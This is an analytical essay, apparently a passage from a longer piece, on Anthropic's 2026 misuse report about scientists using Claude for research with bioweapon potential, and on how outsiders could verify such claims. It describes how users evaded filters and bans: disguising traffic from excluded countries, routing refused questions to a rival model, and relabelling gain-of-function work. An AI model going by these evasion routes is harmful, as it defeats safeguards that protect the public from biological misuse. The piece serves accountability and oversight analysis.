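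After months in a company's offices, outside evaluators might come to share its staff's view of which dangers matter, as CIA analysts sometimes moved towards the military's view. Their value to the public will depend on who pays them, whether the company can end the arrangement after an unfavourable report, and whether they can publish disagreements without its approval.

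## When a company reports on its own users

An evaluator embedded in an AI company can test its models, but some of the company's warnings are about its customers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 10 September 2026, is a misuse report, a company's account of harmful activity it says it found among its users. Most of its 154 pages (Fox Business, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*) cover matters such as hacking, propaganda and fraud, but one chapter describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. Anthropic believed that no private company had published such evidence before.

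### What Anthropic published and withheld

| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| A grant application for altering chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, with the work planned at a military institute | Filters blocked the application, but Claude later helped to edit the project's research papers or similar documents. |
| Weeks of planning and data analysis on how a dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals | Filters kept the researcher on two of Anthropic's weakest models. |
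| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, evade the immune system | Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. |
| An atlas of animal venoms and a system for designing variants of them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines | The work went ahead largely unimpeded. |
| The redesign of toxins by computer for a national research programme | The work went ahead largely unimpeded. |

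Anthropic banned the scientists' accounts after investigating, but in the last three cases Claude had already done a lot of work for them. Several headlines gave the company too much credit by saying it had blocked the scientists. Anthropic says its filters mainly stop novices from making known weapons, so they let through expert research on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. It described them as working scientists, wrote "We do not assert that they intended harm", and argued that naming them could endanger them.

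News reports disagree about whether Anthropic also withheld the names of the viruses and toxins. The New York Times reporter Volz wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company had not disclosed them, although he also described the chikungunya case there. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* says the company left them out "in most cases", while Fox Business listed several.

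Anthropic's own text causes the confusion about what it withheld. It said it was withholding "the specific biological agents", but then named chikungunya and identified the bird flu as an H5 virus. For the third case it named only the orthopoxvirus group. It described the toxins and a haemorrhagic-fever virus in general terms, and gave no exact strains or mutations. Readers can tell roughly what each project was about, but they can't find the laboratory or judge the experiments from this information.

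### Why this resembles an intelligence claim

Someone with the right access can check a score on a virology test by running the test again, but running Claude again cannot confirm what happened in these cases. A tester could ask it to write a chikungunya grant and see whether the filters block the request, but that would not show whether anyone at a military institute had asked for one in May 2026. The evidence is in Anthropic's private records, and the company had to infer from them who the users were and what they wanted.

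Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help, because the two models involved, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, cannot do expert biology. Outsiders could test what the models can do for as long as they are available, although Anthropic was already retiring Sonnet 4 while the researcher was using it. To know how much the researcher gained, they would still need to see the thousands of messages.

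Anthropic's evidence is better in one respect than an informant's story, because the company can read what its users typed. But users can lie, and several people can share an account. The orthopoxvirus application came through a reseller's account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic could not read all of the chikungunya group's traffic, because some of it passed through a service with "zero data retention", which means the content of conversations is not kept.

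The company therefore had to infer what was missing, as intelligence analysts do. Claude later helped to edit the chikungunya project's results and other research documents, so the company inferred that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. From the labels on the bird flu team's data, it judged that the team "likely" had physical access to the viruses. Both conclusions are reasonable, but someone else who saw the same files might disagree.

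Anthropic also argues that skilled weapons scientists would make their requests look harmless, and that some might not know the purpose of their own work. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of people who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. This is a good reason not to take a researcher's stated purpose at face value. But if an innocent-looking conversation counts as a possible disguise, nothing a scientist types can clear them, a problem that also arose in the failed searches in Iraq. An innocent appearance should still lower suspicion a little, because most people who appear to be doing ordinary research are doing it.

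Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they cannot show how common such research is. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science. Some could have had harmful uses, but Anthropic did not say how many. That number would have helped readers judge the scale of the problem better than another case study would.

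### The chikungunya grant

In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make chikungunya spread more easily or escape the immune system, build them into live viruses, and select the most harmful versions in animals. Scientists call this gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger property. Chikungunya can cause severe pain for months and has no licensed treatment. It also circulates naturally, so investigators would struggle to tell a deliberate release from an ordinary outbreak.

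Other facts added to the company's concern:

- The application suggested that civilians were running the project, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.
- The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised where its traffic came from, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries.
- The platform's developer arranged for another company's model to answer questions that Claude would refuse.
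- The operator regained access within days of being banned.
- Later documents from the project described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain.

Most of this could be innocent. Scientists can use such experiments to learn which natural mutations to watch for and to design vaccines. In *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz points out that all the pathogens Anthropic discussed already threaten public health somewhere in the world, and that the American military also studies diseases that could affect its troops. An unnamed expert told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting round a block to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

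The disguised traffic is weaker evidence than it looks, because every scientist in a blocked country has to evade the block to use Claude, whether they study smallpox or wheat. Suppose 5 of every 100 research teams there serve a weapons programme. If all 100 disguise their traffic, the disguise does not help Anthropic find those five.

Misleading descriptions of the research would be stronger evidence of a weapons link. Suppose 4 of the 5 weapons teams disguised their work, and 19 of the 95 innocent teams did the same to protect unpublished results or to get past overcautious filters. The chance that a team was linked to weapons would then rise from 5% to about 17% if it had disguised its work. These numbers are invented, but when innocent projects are much more common, even a team that does something fairly suspicious can still be more likely to be innocent.

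It is also unclear whether the developer or the researchers were responsible for the evasion. The developer built the system that diverted refused questions because customers had complained about Claude's filters, and the chikungunya researchers may not have known how it worked. The change from "gain" to "loss" of function could be a disguise, but it could also accurately describe mutations that weakened the virus.

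To tell the two explanations apart, Koblentz would look at the researchers' publications and interests, the institute's connections and funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. The complete application would also help, since it should show whether the team planned to test a vaccine or treatment. Plans to produce or spread the virus on a large scale would be much harder to explain. Anthropic might have some of this material, but it cannot tell from Claude's records whether a government is running a secret programme, whereas an intelligence agency might be able to find out.

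### What outside experts add

Two former American officials supported Anthropic's account. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said they were real-world evidence that bad actors were secretly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

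Volz reports that Weber and Monarez reviewed the document before its release. He does not say that they saw the accounts, messages or network records behind it. They have the experience to judge whether the story is plausible and the research worrying, but a reviewer who reads only the finished text cannot tell whether Anthropic identified the users correctly or left out facts that favoured them.

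Both also went further than the company did. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists was developing a weapon, and its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". Weber may have been relying on his belief that Russia, China and North Korea all have banned programmes. Even if he is right about that, it does not establish which country these scientists worked in or whether they belonged to such a programme.

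Sceptics have questioned both the danger of the research and the importance of Claude's help. Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* reports that Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal Science that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. He said researchers often take a mutation already seen in nature and study it in a suitable virus or in a pseudovirus, a laboratory stand-in. This is a fair caution about the chapter as a whole, but the stand-in description does not fit the chikungunya team, which planned to use live viruses and select for harmfulness in animals.

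Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of gain-of-function research, rejects Andersen's view in *Anthropic Park 2*. He says that US federal money cannot fund such work on chikungunya, and he complains that the sceptics ignored the users' efforts to hide their identities. But Koblentz did consider those efforts. He told Gounder that the users might have been hiding a weapons programme or might simply have been scientists who wanted the best tools, and that it would be a leap to treat the cases as proof of a secret programme.

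Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, thought scientists could have done everything he had seen in the cases without AI, but that AI put the methods within reach of more people. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, said that current chatbots had not greatly changed the threat but that specialised biology models might. Wain-Hobson quotes both men, and neither contradicts Anthropic's statement that the cases were not evidence of imminent threats that Claude had made worse.

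Outsiders can check some of the document's other cases because Anthropic published indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders can look for in their own records. For a network of deceptive dating apps, Anthropic listed web domains, an internet address and the names of the apps. It published nothing comparable for the biology cases. Addresses might have led readers to the scientists, which is a better reason to withhold evidence than Anthropic would have with a criminal gang, but withholding it leaves the most serious accusations with the least public evidence.

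### Why Anthropic might publish, or keep quiet

The cases make Anthropic look watchful, and they support policies that it favours. The company argues that it can safely offer its most advanced biology abilities only through programmes for trusted users, which it was already developing. Two days after the report came out, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons, according to Enikos' Greek summary of *New York Times* coverage. In the report, Anthropic also accused several Chinese rivals of copying Claude, so it had a commercial interest in stricter controls on access from China as well as a safety argument for them.

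But publishing also exposed Anthropic to criticism. The company admitted that people in countries it tries to exclude had used its product for worrying research, that its ban on the chikungunya platform had failed within days, and that Claude had written much of the code for sending forbidden questions elsewhere. Customers and regulators could reasonably ask why the company had not noticed sooner. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had a different complaint, Common Dreams reported: "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

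People usually find an embarrassing admission more believable than a boast. By that standard, Anthropic's account of its failures deserves more trust than its claim that its filters work "robustly". But the standard is less reliable here, because the failures also help the company argue that filters are not enough and that suppliers need to check who their users are.

Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for detecting the attempts and making them public. He also noted, as quoted by Gounder, that the company had acted voluntarily. A company that reports voluntarily can choose which cases the public hears about. If misuse reports bring only criticism, rivals have a reason to look less carefully or stay silent, and a company that reports nothing may seem safer than one that searches hard.

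### How someone could check

Anthropic says it shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities. Officials with security clearances could compare those findings with secret information about the military institute, including the kind of evidence Koblentz wants. They could then publish a short statement saying whether they agreed with Anthropic and how confident they were, without naming the laboratory.

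Such a statement would be useful only if the officials had evidence of their own, because an agency whose suspicion of the institute came mainly from Anthropic would only be repeating the company's claim. The public would also have to trust the officials, who might want support for a tougher policy towards the country concerned.

Other AI companies could check different facts. The platform sent refused questions to a competitor's model, so that competitor may have a record of them. If both companies logged the same question within seconds of each other, they could confirm that someone asked it and that it reached the second model. They could also learn how that model answered, which Anthropic did not report. A competitor would have little to gain from admitting that its model had helped, so its confirmation would be fairly convincing.

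Matching records would not prove that the user told the truth, because the same person would have told both companies the same thing. The competitor may have deleted the conversation, or may be based in another country and unwilling to cooperate. And if companies routinely compared what users typed, innocent users would lose some privacy.

An independent auditor with access to Anthropic's logs could test the account more thoroughly by reading the conversations behind all five cases, checking how the company identified the users, and looking for omitted details that suggest an innocent purpose. The auditor could also examine all 35 or so projects from the 30-day search and report how many were really worrying and whether Anthropic applied the same standard to each.

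Anthropic has previously shared unpublished documents with METR, whose *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. That review covered a different risk and did not involve users' conversations, but it shows that an outside reviewer can receive confidential material and still disagree with the company in public.

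Anthropic could make a later audit more reliable by publishing a digital fingerprint of its records now. The fingerprint is a short code, computed from the files, that would change if anyone altered them, and it reveals nothing about their contents. Years later, an auditor could use it to confirm that the company had not edited the records since publishing the fingerprint, but not that the records were complete. If a customer's traffic passed through a service that kept no content, neither Anthropic nor the auditor would have any conversations to read.
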